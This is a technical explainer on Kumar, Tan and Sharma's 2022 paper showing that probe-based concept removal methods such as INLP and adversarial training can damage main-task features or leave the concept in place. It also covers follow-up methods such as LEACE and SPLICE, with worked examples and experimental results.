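# Kumar, Tan and Sharma on the Unreliability of Probing Classifiers

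## Probing classifiers, concept removal and the question the paper asked

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained to predict a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing it. The property, called a concept, might be the tense of a verb or the gender of the person a text describes. Some methods use a probe to delete a concept from the network's internals, for instance so that a hiring system cannot take gender into account. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argued that such deletion can leave the concept in place, damage the information the network needs for its main task, or do both. They attributed these failures to the probe.

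Abhinav Kumar and Amit Sharma were at Microsoft Research, and Chenhao Tan was at the University of Chicago. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in July 2022, presented it at a workshop on spurious correlations at the machine-learning conference ICML, and published it at NeurIPS the same year. They last revised it in June 2023.

### Representations, probes and margins

A network that reads a short biography and names the person's profession first turns the text into a long list of numbers, called its representation and written z. A final layer then picks a profession from z. The task doesn't require the network to predict gender, but biographies are full of pronouns and first names, and traces of them end up in z. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Null It Out*, using 393,423 biographies from the web that covered 28 professions. One of their classifiers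 worked on representations from BERT, a widely used language model. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier recognised its male and female members. The gap between the sexes was strongly correlated with the share of women in the profession (0.88).

A linear probe for gender computes w·z + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant, and predicts one gender if the result is above zero and the other if it is below. Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples while the network stays fixed. The points where w·z + b is zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface in the space of representations, and w is perpendicular to it. Moving z changes the probe's output only if the move has a component along w.

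The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. It matters because accuracy alone often doesn't determine which boundary a probe learns. If men's and women's biographies form two well-separated clouds, many boundaries with different tilts divide them without error. Max-margin training produces the one with the largest margin. The examples nearest to it, called margin points, determine its position, and all the others could shift a little without moving it.

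### Present, used, removable

Researchers have used probes to ask whether a concept can be predicted from a network's representation, whether the network uses the concept in its decisions, and whether the concept can be removed. High probe accuracy shows only that the concept can be predicted. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limit to the procedure. Researchers train the network, freeze it, and then train the probe on the representations it produces, so the network's original task plays no part in training the probe. The biography network could carry gender all the way to its last layer and still answer "surgeon" purely because the text mentions surgery.

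"Detection" in the title of Kumar, Tan and Sharma's paper refers to finding out whether a concept is present in a model's representation and whether the model uses it. It does not refer to flagging deceptive or harmful behaviour in a running model, which is a separate use of probes with its own evidence.

### How the removal methods work

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which is applied to a network that has finished training. INLP trains a linear probe to predict gender from the network's representations, then deletes from every representation its component along the probe's direction. If w has length 1, the new representation is z − (w·z)w. The probe's output is then the same for every biography. One round is seldom enough, because information about gender usually lies along many directions, so INLP trains a new probe on the altered representations,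 deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common gender. Ravfogel and colleagues call the resulting representations linearly guarded. The final step is to retrain the network's last layer to predict professions from them.

For the BERT biographies this took 300 probes. The overall gap between the sexes fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy at naming professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Accuracy may have fallen because the classifier had relied on gender, in which case the loss is a consequence of making it fairer, or because the projections removed information about professions. The two accuracy figures are not enough to tell which. Ravfogel and colleagues also acknowledged that the method protects only against linear classifiers. In a separate test on word vectors, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting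 gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%.

Adversarial removal happens during training instead. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe a set-up with three parts: an encoder that turns a tweet into a representation, a classifier that predicts the tweet's sentiment from it, and a probe, here called the adversary, that predicts the author's race from it. The adversary trains to succeed. The encoder trains to help the sentiment classifier and to make the adversary fail, so it minimises

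(sentiment loss) − λ × (adversary's loss),

where λ sets how much weight the adversary's failure carries. In practice a "gradient reversal" layer sits between encoder and adversary. It passes representations forward unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the training signal by −λ, so that every correction that would have made race easier to read makes it harder.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used removal to test whether a network relies on a concept. They reasoned that deleting the concept should hurt the network's performance if the network relies on it, and make little difference otherwise. They applied INLP to BERT's representations and measured how well the model could still predict words. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting information about where phrases begin barely changed accuracy (94.0% before,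 94.2% after), although a probe could identify phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal hurt performance.

Elazar and colleagues recognized that INLP might also delete features that merely correlate with the target property, so they added two controls. The first deletes the same number of directions at random. For coarse parts of speech, this left accuracy at 89.7%, while INLP reduced it to 61.9%, so INLP's effect was not just due to having fewer directions. The control is less reassuring for grammatical dependencies, where deleting INLP's 738 directions reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random ones reduced it to 12.3%. The second control gives the model back the property's true value, retrains the later layers and checks whether performance recovers. It recovered for parts of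 speech but not fully for dependencies, and they concluded that INLP must have removed some unrelated features along with the dependency information. They also conceded that recovery does not prove that INLP removed only the target property, since a model can make up for lost features once it has the true value.

All three procedures use the probe as a proxy for the concept. INLP deletes whatever direction the probe used, even if that direction doesn't represent only gender. Suppose a representation had just two numbers, one for profession and one for gender, and a biography were at (3, 2). If the probe uses only the gender number, w = (0, 1) and the projection gives (3, 0), which removes gender and leaves profession intact. If the probe uses both numbers, with w = (0.6, 0.8), the projection gives (0.96, −0.72), which removes more than two thirds of the profession number and leaves some of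 the gender number. Amnesic probing has the same problem, because it would treat the resulting drop in accuracy as a sign that the network had been using gender. Adversarial removal rewards the encoder for defeating its particular adversary, whether or not the encoder does so by hiding gender.

### Criticism of probing before 2022

Doubts about probes were several years old by the time Kumar, Tan and Sharma wrote. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict the tags from the representations of a language model called ELMo. Grammar does not help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on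 real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Probes on ELMo's first layer also did slightly better at parts of speech than probes on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that this may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. On that explanation, the probes use word identity, one specific kind of correlated feature, to help predict part of speech.

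Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, challenged the inference that a network uses a property because the property is present in its representations. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one such network with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both figures fell to about 61%, still above chance. They took this to mean that a successful probe shows only that "some property correlated with" the one of interest is in the representation, and does not identify which property that is.

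The evidence was mixed. Belinkov discusses the amnesic results alongside an earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's representations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement, so in this case the probe seems to have found something the model used.

The most direct warning about removal came from Elazar and Goldberg themselves. During their adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance, which looked like complete success. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new probe of the same design on the same data, it recovered race, gender or age with 56.0% to 63.1% accuracy, depending on the task. Where they had skewed the training data so that one gender wrote most of the positive tweets, they trained and tested the new probe on balanced data, because otherwise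 the correlation could have let it score well on gender just by learning sentiment.

### What the paper added

Before this paper, the failures of probes were usually explained in terms of accuracy. If a concept's own features predict it imperfectly and a correlated feature fills the gap, a probe trained for accuracy will use the correlated feature. This implies that a probe for gender would rely only on gender features if the network encoded gender cleanly enough. Kumar, Tan and Sharma set out to show that a probe can use correlated features even then.

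Kumar, Tan and Sharma needed to define a concept's own features without using a probe, so they took a definition from causal reasoning. They call a feature (one of the numbers in z) concept-causal if changing the concept's value, and the input text to match, changes the feature. For example, if a surgeon's biography is rewritten to describe a woman instead of a man, the features that change are concept-causal for gender. A feature that tracks mentions of operating theatres does not change, so it is not concept-causal, even if it predicts gender rather well in a data set where most surgeons are men. For simplicity, they treat all features that are not concept-causal as main-task features, meaning ones that serve the network's actual job.

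Removal is successful, then, if the new representation contains no concept-causal features and the main-task features are undamaged. Kumar and colleagues write that some residue of the concept is tolerable in practice, but that removal should not take away main-task features that correlate with the concept.

This is a different target from linear guardedness, and the two conflict when the concept and the task are correlated. Imagine equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, with men making up 80% of the surgeons and 20% of the nurses. Profession alone then predicts gender correctly for 80% of the biographies. Linear guardedness requires that no linear probe beat 50%, so a representation can meet it only by losing some linearly readable information about profession. If INLP removed that information, it would meet its designers' goal but fail the later criterion. The disagreement is therefore partly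 about what removal should mean. Ravfogel and colleagues had partly addressed this problem, although for another reason. They wanted gender to be unreadable within each profession as well as overall, so in their biography experiments they trained each probe on members of a single profession, where the profession label is constant and cannot help predict gender.

To test the optimistic view, Kumar and colleagues made conditions as favorable to the probe as they could. They assumed that the representation keeps concept-causal and main-task features in separate coordinates, and that a linear probe can classify every training example correctly using the concept-causal features alone. Correlated features therefore cannot improve its training accuracy. They proved that a max-margin probe still gives weight to the main-task features if those features also separate the concept's labels on the margin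 points. This cannot be detected from the probe's training accuracy, which is perfect whether or not it uses those features.

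## What the paper proves, and how far the proofs reach

### The lemma about the probe

The result about max-margin probes is Lemma 3.1 of the paper. Kumar and colleagues write the frozen representation as z = [z_m, z_p], where z_p holds the concept-causal features, which suffice to predict the concept perfectly, and z_m holds everything else. Among the probes that use z_p alone, call the one with the largest margin the clean probe. If some weighted sum of z_m also gets the concept label right on the clean probe's margin points, and the data are centred on zero so that the probe needs no constant term, then the max-margin probe has the form

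w_p·z_p + w_m·z_m, with w_m ≠ 0.

The proof tilts the clean probe slightly and shows that its margin grows. Give each example a score: the probe's output, with the sign flipped for negative labels, so that a positive score means a correct answer. Scale the clean weights w so that the margin points score exactly 1. The tilted probe then gives an example with label y (+1 or −1) the score

y × [α(w·z_p) + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)(e·z_m)],

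where e is a direction in z_m that separates the margin points and α is slightly below 1. The tilted weights have the same length as the clean ones, so the probe with the higher lowest score has the wider margin. At a margin point, the tilt costs 1 − α and gains something proportional to √(1 − α²). Near α = 1 the gain wins easily: at α = 0.99 the cost is 0.01, while √(1 − α²) is 0.14. Every other example started above 1. Some of them may lose from the tilt, but a small enough tilt keeps them all above 1. So the tilted probe has the wider margin, and the clean probe cannot be the max-margin solution.

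Most people train probes with a logistic loss instead. Kumar and colleagues rely on the known result that, on separable data and under mild conditions, logistic training converges to the max-margin direction if it runs forever. A probe trained for only a few minutes may point in a different direction.

### Six points and one projection

Six examples are enough to show the consequences for INLP. Each has the form (z_m, z_p), where the sign of z_m is the main-task label and the sign of z_p is the concept label. The examples are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The two labels agree on four of the six, so the predictive correlation κ, the share of examples on which they agree, is 4/6.

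The clean probe uses only z_p. Its margin points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at distance 1 from the boundary. At both points z_m has the same sign as z_p, so the lemma applies. The margin is largest, at √2 (about 1.41), when the probe tilts by 45 degrees to point along (1, 1)/√2. Both probes classify all six points correctly. Logistic training from zero weights takes its first step along (1, 7), 8 degrees from the clean direction, and approaches 45 degrees in the limit. So how much a probe uses z_m depends partly on how long it trains.

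INLP now deletes the component along (1, 1)/√2, which moves each point to ((z_m − z_p)/2, (z_p − z_m)/2).

| Example | Main-task label | Concept label | After one INLP step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | + | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | − | − | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | − | + | (−2, 2) |
| (1, −3) | + | − | (2, −2) |
| (1, 3) | + | + | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, −3) | − | − | (1, −1) |

Suppose a clean main-task classifier predicts the sign of the first coordinate. Before INLP, it gets all six points right. Afterwards, it gets two right and two wrong, and makes no prediction for the two points at zero. On the four non-zero points, its prediction is always the opposite of the concept label, so INLP has made a classifier that ignored the concept predict it with the sign reversed. The concept can also still be read from the second coordinate of those four points. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude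 from the lost accuracy that the original classifier had used the concept.

Theorem 3.2 generalises this. Let ŵ_m and ŵ_p be the two blocks of the probe's weight vector, scaled so that the whole vector has length 1. After one step, the main-task block is

z_m − (ŵ_m·z_m)ŵ_m − (ŵ_p·z_p)ŵ_m.

The last term carries concept information into the main-task block, and a matching term carries main-task information into the concept block. Later steps can't undo this mixing, because a projection sends different points to the same place, as it did with (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The theorem also covers a probe that gives z_p no weight, in which case the projection damages z_m and leaves the concept untouched. Kumar and colleagues think this very unlikely, since a probe using only z_m would have to separate the concept labels on the whole data set, with a wider margin than any probe that also used z_p.

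The rest of the theorem covers further rounds of INLP. In the example, a new linear probe can still classify the concept correctly on five of the six points, so INLP runs a second round. All the points now lie on one line, so the new probe can use only that direction, and removing it sends every point to (0, 0). In general, each step shortens a representation if the new probe uses a direction that earlier probes did not cover and the representation has some component along it. After enough steps, all representations are reduced to zero.

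This is correct, but it doesn't depend on the lemma. A representation with d coordinates has only d independent directions, so deleting d of them destroys all the information, even if they are chosen at random. The theorem doesn't give the number of rounds INLP needs before linear probes fail, which is what matters in practice.

### Adversarial removal

For adversarial removal, Kumar and colleagues freeze the representation z and add a trainable linear layer, whose output goes to both the main-task classifier and the adversary. The main-task classifier uses only one direction of that output, so the proof reduces the output to a single number, ζ, which the adversary multiplies by a trainable factor β. The ideal encoder computes ζ from z_m alone.

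Theorem 3.3 applies the lemma with the roles of the main task and the probing task swapped. If z_m separates the main-task labels perfectly, and z_p also separates them on the margin points of the clean main-task classifier, then mixing a little z_p into ζ widens the main-task margin. The six points above do not meet this condition, because all of them are margin points for the main task and z_p has the wrong sign on two. Swapping the coordinates of each point gives a set that does: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1), (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, −1).

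On this set, the encoder ζ = z_m gives the main task a margin of 1, and ζ = (z_m + z_p)/√2 gives it a margin of √2. With either encoder, the sign of ζ matches the main-task label on every point, so an adversary that guesses the concept from that sign scores 4 out of 6 against both. But the second encoder has kept the concept. It maps (3, 1) to 2.83 and (3, −1) to 1.41, although those examples differ only in the concept, while the desired encoder maps both to 3. The adversary's accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two encoders, and the main-task objective favors the wrong one because its margin is wider.

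The theorem also includes a stronger result, that the wrong encoder does better on the combined adversarial objective even when the adversary's gain is counted. This requires two further assumptions. First, the main-task and concept labels must agree on every margin point of the clean main-task classifier. Second, z_p must favour the main-task label at those points more strongly than it favours the concept label at the adversary's own margin points, by a factor of |β|. In the swapped example, the second assumption reduces to |β| < 1. The adversary adjusts β during training, so it is hard to know in advance whether this assumption will hold.

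Even the stronger claim shows only that some small step away from the desired encoder improves the objective, which can lead training away from that encoder. It doesn't establish where training ends up or how much of the concept survives there.

### What the proofs leave open

Lemma 3.1 has a similar gap. It proves that w_m is not zero, but not how large it is. If the two exceptions among the original six points, (−1, 3) and (1, −3), are moved to (−1, 1.2) and (1, −1.2), κ is still 4/6 and the lemma still applies. But the best tilt is now only about 6 degrees, because a larger one would bring the moved points too close to the boundary. One INLP step leaves a first coordinate of roughly 0.99·z_m − 0.10·z_p, which has the correct main-task sign on all six points. The lemma applies to both this mild case and the ruinous one, and only measurements on real networks can show which is typical.

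κ does not determine whether the lemma's condition holds, either. Removing (1, 3) and (−1, −3) from the original set leaves four points in which the labels agree exactly half the time, so neither label helps to predict the other. The max-margin probe still points along (1, 1)/√2, because the examples that fix its position remain. The lemma's condition concerns a handful of examples near the boundary, and a data set with balanced labels can satisfy it.

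A probe can use the main-task feature even when the lemma's condition on the margin points fails. Kumar and colleagues show that this condition is necessary only when the concept has a single feature. With two concept features, a probe can change its weights within z_p while giving weight to z_m. Suppose the data consist of two examples with a positive concept label and their mirror images with negative labels. The two positive examples have concept features (1, 1) and (1, −3) and main-task features 1 and −1. The clean probe uses only the first concept feature, and all four examples are its margin points. The main-task feature takes both signs within each label, so the lemma's condition fails. The max-margin probe still gives the main-task feature 0.4 times the weight of the first concept feature.

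The proofs cover INLP and adversarial removal when they use linear probes on a frozen representation whose features are cleanly separated. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any other method based on probing classifiers will fail in similar ways.

### Erasing a concept without a probe

The main theoretical reply is *LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). They accept the criticism of INLP and cite Kumar and colleagues for INLP's "collateral damage". Their method, least-squares concept erasure, computes the projection directly from averages over the data, without a probe.

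It rests on Belrose and colleagues' exact account of linear guardedness, which they define by expected loss instead of accuracy. A concept is linearly guarded when no linear predictor of it can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. They proved that, for convex losses, this holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept, or equivalently when every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept label. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's expected loss is at least what it would be if every example sat at the average of its concept group. If those averages are equal, the predictor would give the same output for all of them, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

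To erase a two-valued concept, one computes the covariance of each coordinate with the concept label and deletes the direction those covariances define. LEACE first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no two coordinates correlate, deletes the direction in the rescaled data, and then reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear maps (with a constant shift allowed) that achieve guardedness, LEACE changes the representations least in mean squared distance.

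On the original six points, the covariances are proportional to (1, 7), which is much closer to the clean direction than the max-margin probe's (1, 1). After LEACE, the first coordinate is about 0.92·z_m − 0.13·z_p and the second is always −0.6 times the first, so only one number's worth of information remains. The first coordinate is 0.79 for (1, 1), 0.53 for (1, 3) and 1.32 for (1, −3), with the same values negated for their mirror images. All six main-task labels can still be recovered. On the four-point set with unrelated labels, LEACE leaves z_m unchanged. Some of INLP's damage therefore came from using only a few margin points to set the direction, and an eraser that averages over all the data avoids that damage.

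### What linear guardedness promises

The sign of LEACE's first coordinate still matches the concept label on four of the six points, while a constant guess would match only three. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is about expected loss. The sign is wrong on the two points furthest from zero, at ±1.32, and these exactly offset the four on which it is right (0.79 + 0.53 = 1.32). Putting any weight on this coordinate would therefore increase a linear predictor's loss on some points by at least as much as it reduced the loss on the others. The sign alone can still beat a constant guess because it ignores distance.

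Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, point out that guardedness defined by loss does not bound accuracy. They also prove that a main-task classifier with two possible answers, trained on guarded representations, cannot reveal the concept through its answers if the representation is guarded against predictors limited to two fixed levels of confidence. The six points do not meet this condition, because a predictor that always had two-thirds confidence in the sign would beat a constant guess.

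The protection can fail when a classifier chooses among more than two answers. For example, the data might form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the concept label alternating from quadrant to quadrant. The points under each label can have the same average, so the data can be linearly guarded, yet a four-way classifier that identifies the quadrant reveals the concept completely. This matters for tasks such as choosing among 28 professions.

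LEACE's guarantee, like INLP's, does not cover non-linear readers. On the six points, a reader that reverses its answer whenever LEACE's number is more than 1 away from zero recovers every concept label. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can stop non-linear readers without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

LEACE also does not resolve the conflict between guardedness and Kumar and colleagues' causal standard. Because the labels are correlated, z_m averages 1/3 among examples with a positive concept label and −1/3 among the rest. Guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so LEACE includes a −0.13·z_p term in its first coordinate to cancel the difference. This term makes the main-task coordinate change when the concept changes, so the coordinate is concept-causal by Kumar and colleagues' definition. The output they would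 want, (z_m, 0), is not linearly guarded.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no eraser can avoid this. When binary task and concept labels are correlated, a representation cannot be linearly guarded both over the whole data set and within each task label while still keeping the average representations of the two task classes apart. In the example, LEACE does not achieve guardedness within each task label. Among the three points with a positive main-task label, the number it outputs is below 1 when the concept is positive and above 1 when it is negative, so anyone who knows the main-task label can read the concept perfectly.

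He and colleagues propose removing only the covariance that remains within each task label. On the six points, their version maps every example to (z_m, z_m/3). This keeps the main-task feature whole and leaves the concept predictable only through its correlation with the task, which is what Kumar and colleagues asked of a removal method. However, fitting it requires examples labelled for both the main task and the concept, and this result holds only because z_m does not vary within a main-task label. If a main-task feature varied with the concept within a label, the method would remove part of that feature too.

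## Experiments on concept removal in text classifiers

The proofs show that removal can go wrong but not how badly. Kumar and colleagues measured the damage on trained text classifiers, without requiring max-margin training or cleanly separated features.

### Data and measures

They paired four main tasks with concepts that can correlate with them.

| Data set | Main task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
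| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words, such as "never", in the second sentence |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, estimated from wording and location |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain number words? | Sentence length |

Kumar, Tan and Sharma drew 10,000 examples from each real data set and varied κ by changing the proportion of examples whose two labels matched. They took the representations from RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, after training it on the main task. They repeated the tests with BERT and averaged every result over three runs with different random seeds.

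The synthetic sentences allow a direct test of what a classifier uses. Each has ten random words, either all numbers or all ordinary words such as "river", and adding the word "pad" ten times makes it long. Kumar and colleagues could therefore change the length without changing the number words, and measure how much the classifier's predicted probability changed, which should be very little if the classifier ignores length.

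Nobody can rewrite a tweet so neatly that only its author's race changes. For the real data they introduced a spuriousness score, which uses the examples where the usual correlation is reversed. In MultiNLI these are contradictions without a negation word and non-contradictions with one. If A is a classifier's accuracy on these examples and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier, the score is

ψ = |1 − A/A*|.

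Kumar, Tan and Sharma trained the clean classifier on examples that all share one value of the concept, such as sentence pairs without negation words, so that the concept could not help predict the label. If this classifier gets 80% of the examples that break the usual correlation between concept and label right, and another classifier gets 60%, the second has a spuriousness score of 0.25.

The score can mislead when a classifier is bad. One that guesses at random gets 50% of the reversed examples right and so scores 0.375 in the same case, although it uses no information from the input. On the synthetic data, the score's correlation with the direct measure was 0.83 when Kumar, Tan and Sharma flipped 10% of the labels at random and 0.95 when they flipped 30%. The p-values they report (0.040 and 0.003) correspond to about six data points each, all from adversarial removal, so the correlations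 are fairly weak support for using the score elsewhere.

### INLP on classifiers that ignore the concept

It's hard to know what a correct removal should change in an ordinary network. Kumar and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting with a clean classifier, which has nothing to correct, so removal should leave its predictions unchanged. They recommend this as a sanity check for any removal method.

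INLP failed this test. In the main tests, Kumar, Tan and Sharma froze both the encoder and the classifier, then ran INLP with probes trained on data with different values of κ. On MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance for every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. On the synthetic data, it fell to 50% at every κ, including 0.5, and fell sooner when κ was higher.

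On real data, the harm from INLP depended on which directions the probes chose, not just on how many were deleted. INLP ran for about 20 rounds on RoBERTa's 768-dimensional representation, and at κ = 0.5 the classifiers went through the same number of deletions without collapsing to chance. The synthetic result is less clear, because deleting enough directions ruins any representation, and 20 rounds delete a fifth of the 100 dimensions in the synthetic data.

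Under the theorem, repeated projection can shrink representations to zero, but this prediction failed on real data, where their length decreased without approaching zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa also encodes features unrelated to the concept, which the probes do not need. In any case, removing 20 of 768 dimensions is far too little for the theorem to imply a length of zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues had recommended stopping INLP when main-task accuracy starts to drop. On the synthetic data at κ = 0.8, following that rule would have left the classifier more sensitive to sentence length than it was before INLP. When accuracy first fell, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, because the projections had mixed length into the features the classifier used.

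A frozen classifier is a harsh test, since it can fail even when the information it needs remains in another form. INLP's designers retrain the last layer for this reason. When Kumar and colleagues retrained it after every round, the losses were smaller, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% for κ above 0.8 on all three data sets they report (the synthetic one, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE). On the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, stopping at the first drop in accuracy left about 10 points of sensitivity to length. These results are more damaging than the frozen-classifier ones for INLP as people use it, though they concern strong correlations.

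### Detecting a concept that isn't there

Kumar and colleagues also trained probes to find negation or sentence length in the same clean classifiers' representations, which by design should not contain them. At κ = 0.5 the probes scored about 50%, as they should when the concept is absent. Their accuracy rose with κ in the probing data, even though the encoder stayed the same, because the probes were reading main-task features. In another test, where the concept was present, a probe found it with about 94.5% accuracy at κ = 0.5. Its accuracy also rose with κ, which would give a researcher unwarranted extra confidence.

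The claim that the concept was absent rests partly on a linear probe scoring at chance, and a stronger probe might have detected the concept. But the inflation at higher κ doesn't depend on that claim. Evaluating a probe on balanced data, as Elazar and Goldberg did for their adversary, would expose the inflation.

The INLP results also confirm that amnesic probing can give a false positive, since these classifiers lost accuracy even though using the concept would not have helped them with their task. Comparing INLP with the deletion of random directions does little to prevent this error, because INLP's probes pick out directions that align with the main-task features, which random directions seldom do.

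### Adversarial removal

For adversarial removal, Kumar and colleagues tried values of λ, the weight on the adversary's failure, from 0.00001 to 2, and kept the one that reduced the spuriousness score most without hurting main-task accuracy. This makes the score easier to trust, because a high value is unlikely to come from a classifier that can no longer do the main task.

On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave lower scores than ordinary training at every κ, but the scores remained well above zero. On the Twitter sets it made no significant difference. The adversary's accuracy settled above 50%, at a level that rose with κ. This would be expected even after perfect removal, since the main-task features still predict the concept, but, as in the proof, an encoder that has kept some of the concept can produce the same accuracy.

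Kumar and colleagues also report that the method can make a clean classifier worse. They trained one on MultiNLI data with κ = 0.5, then switched on adversarial removal, and its spuriousness score rose. But the second phase also introduced correlated data. Ordinary training on such data produces a classifier that relies on negation even more, so the adversary may not have caused the rise.

The synthetic data give better evidence against the adversary. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary training scored zero at every κ, while adversarial training gave a positive score that grew with κ. With no flipped labels, both scored zero. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. The adversarially trained classifier became less sensitive to sentence length as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9.

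Kumar, Tan and Sharma point to two alternatives that don't need a probe. One is to write a counterfactual partner for each training text, which breaks the correlation but keeps the rest of the meaning, and train the network to represent both texts alike. For example, if a sentence uses "never" to contradict the one before it, the partner might make the contradiction without a negation word. How well this works depends on whether the rewrites cover all the ways the concept appears. The other is to constrain the classifier's predictions instead of its representation, for example by requiring similar error rates for men and women. They consider this better defined and easier to interpret when the goal is fair decisions.

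### Changing a concept instead of removing it

Researchers who edit representations to learn how a model works can switch a property to its opposite, say from singular to plural, instead of deleting it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared such counterfactual edits with removal in BERT.

Their task was to fill in a missing verb that agrees with its subject. In a sentence about "the boy with the keys", the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited the subject's grammatical number and fed the result to separate validation probes. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output for the subject comes to the intended one, which is the opposite number after a counterfactual edit and an even split between singular and plural after removal. Selectivity measures how little the output for the other noun changes.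 Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. They trained the validation probes on sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, citing Kumar and colleagues' finding as the reason.

These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
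| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

RLACE learns a projection by training it against a linear probe. The three non-linear methods adjust the representation until a small neural network predicts the opposite grammatical number. These three methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three layers.

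The most informative comparison is between AlterRep and INLP, because Canby and colleagues used the same probes for both. AlterRep pushes a representation across the probes' boundaries, while INLP deletes the directions the probes found. Since AlterRep was fully complete, probes that found the wrong directions can't fully explain INLP's low completeness.

The way completeness is measured may be part of the explanation. Suppose INLP erased the subject's number perfectly and the validation probe then answered "plural" with 95% confidence for every sentence. Its answers would carry no information about the subject, yet completeness would be only 0.1, because the output is far from an even split. Canby and colleagues offer a related explanation. An English subject always has a number, so no real sentence matches a representation without one, and the validation probes were never trained on anything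 like it.

Canby and colleagues argue that Kumar and colleagues used evidence against removal to cast doubt on causal probing more broadly, meaning any method that edits a property and watches the model's behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, since Kumar and colleagues tested no counterfactual edits. But Canby and colleagues also say that earlier work had demonstrated the failures only for preventing a model from being fine-tuned to use the property. The main INLP tests of 2022 don't fit that description, because they kept the encoder and classifier frozen during removal. Only an additional experiment retrained the last layer. Counterfactual edits also have side effects, and AlterRep disturbed the other noun's number slightly more than INLP did.

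### Protecting the main task

Shauli Ravfogel, INLP's lead author, has accepted that INLP can find substantially wrong directions in constructed cases, but maintains that such methods are effective in practice. Ravfogel later worked on a method that explicitly protects the main task, which Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) named SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* and which is called SPLINCE in later work. Like LEACE, it removes every coordinate's covariance with the concept, but it also keeps each coordinate's covariance with the main-task label unchanged. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it picks the one that changes the representations least. According to Holsteg and colleagues, earlier attempts to preserve task information, such as joint subspace estimation, gave up linear guardedness.

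They also proved that the extra condition often makes no difference. A projection's kernel is the set of directions it deletes, and its range is the set of directions in which the projected points lie. If two projections have the same kernel, a linear final layer retrained on the output of either one makes the same predictions, even if their ranges differ, provided that training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and has a unique best solution.

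In the six-point example from the proofs, LEACE and SPLICE both delete the direction (1, 7) and keep the quantity 7z_m − z_p. LEACE stores this quantity along the direction (5, −3), and SPLICE stores it along (3, 1). A retrained layer can recover it from either direction by adjusting its weights. But where it is stored matters if the layer is frozen or large weights are penalized.

Holsteg and colleagues tested the methods on the biographies that Ravfogel and colleagues had used for INLP. They reduced the task to recognising professors, varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male, and retrained the last layer with regularisation. As the correlation grew, SPLICE became more accurate than LEACE and SAL, another method that guarantees linear guardedness. The test data had no such correlation, so these gains did not come from using gender as a shortcut. When 90% of the professors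 and non-professors fitted the pattern, LEACE kept 7% of the squared size of the covariance with the professor label, and SAL kept 0.1%.

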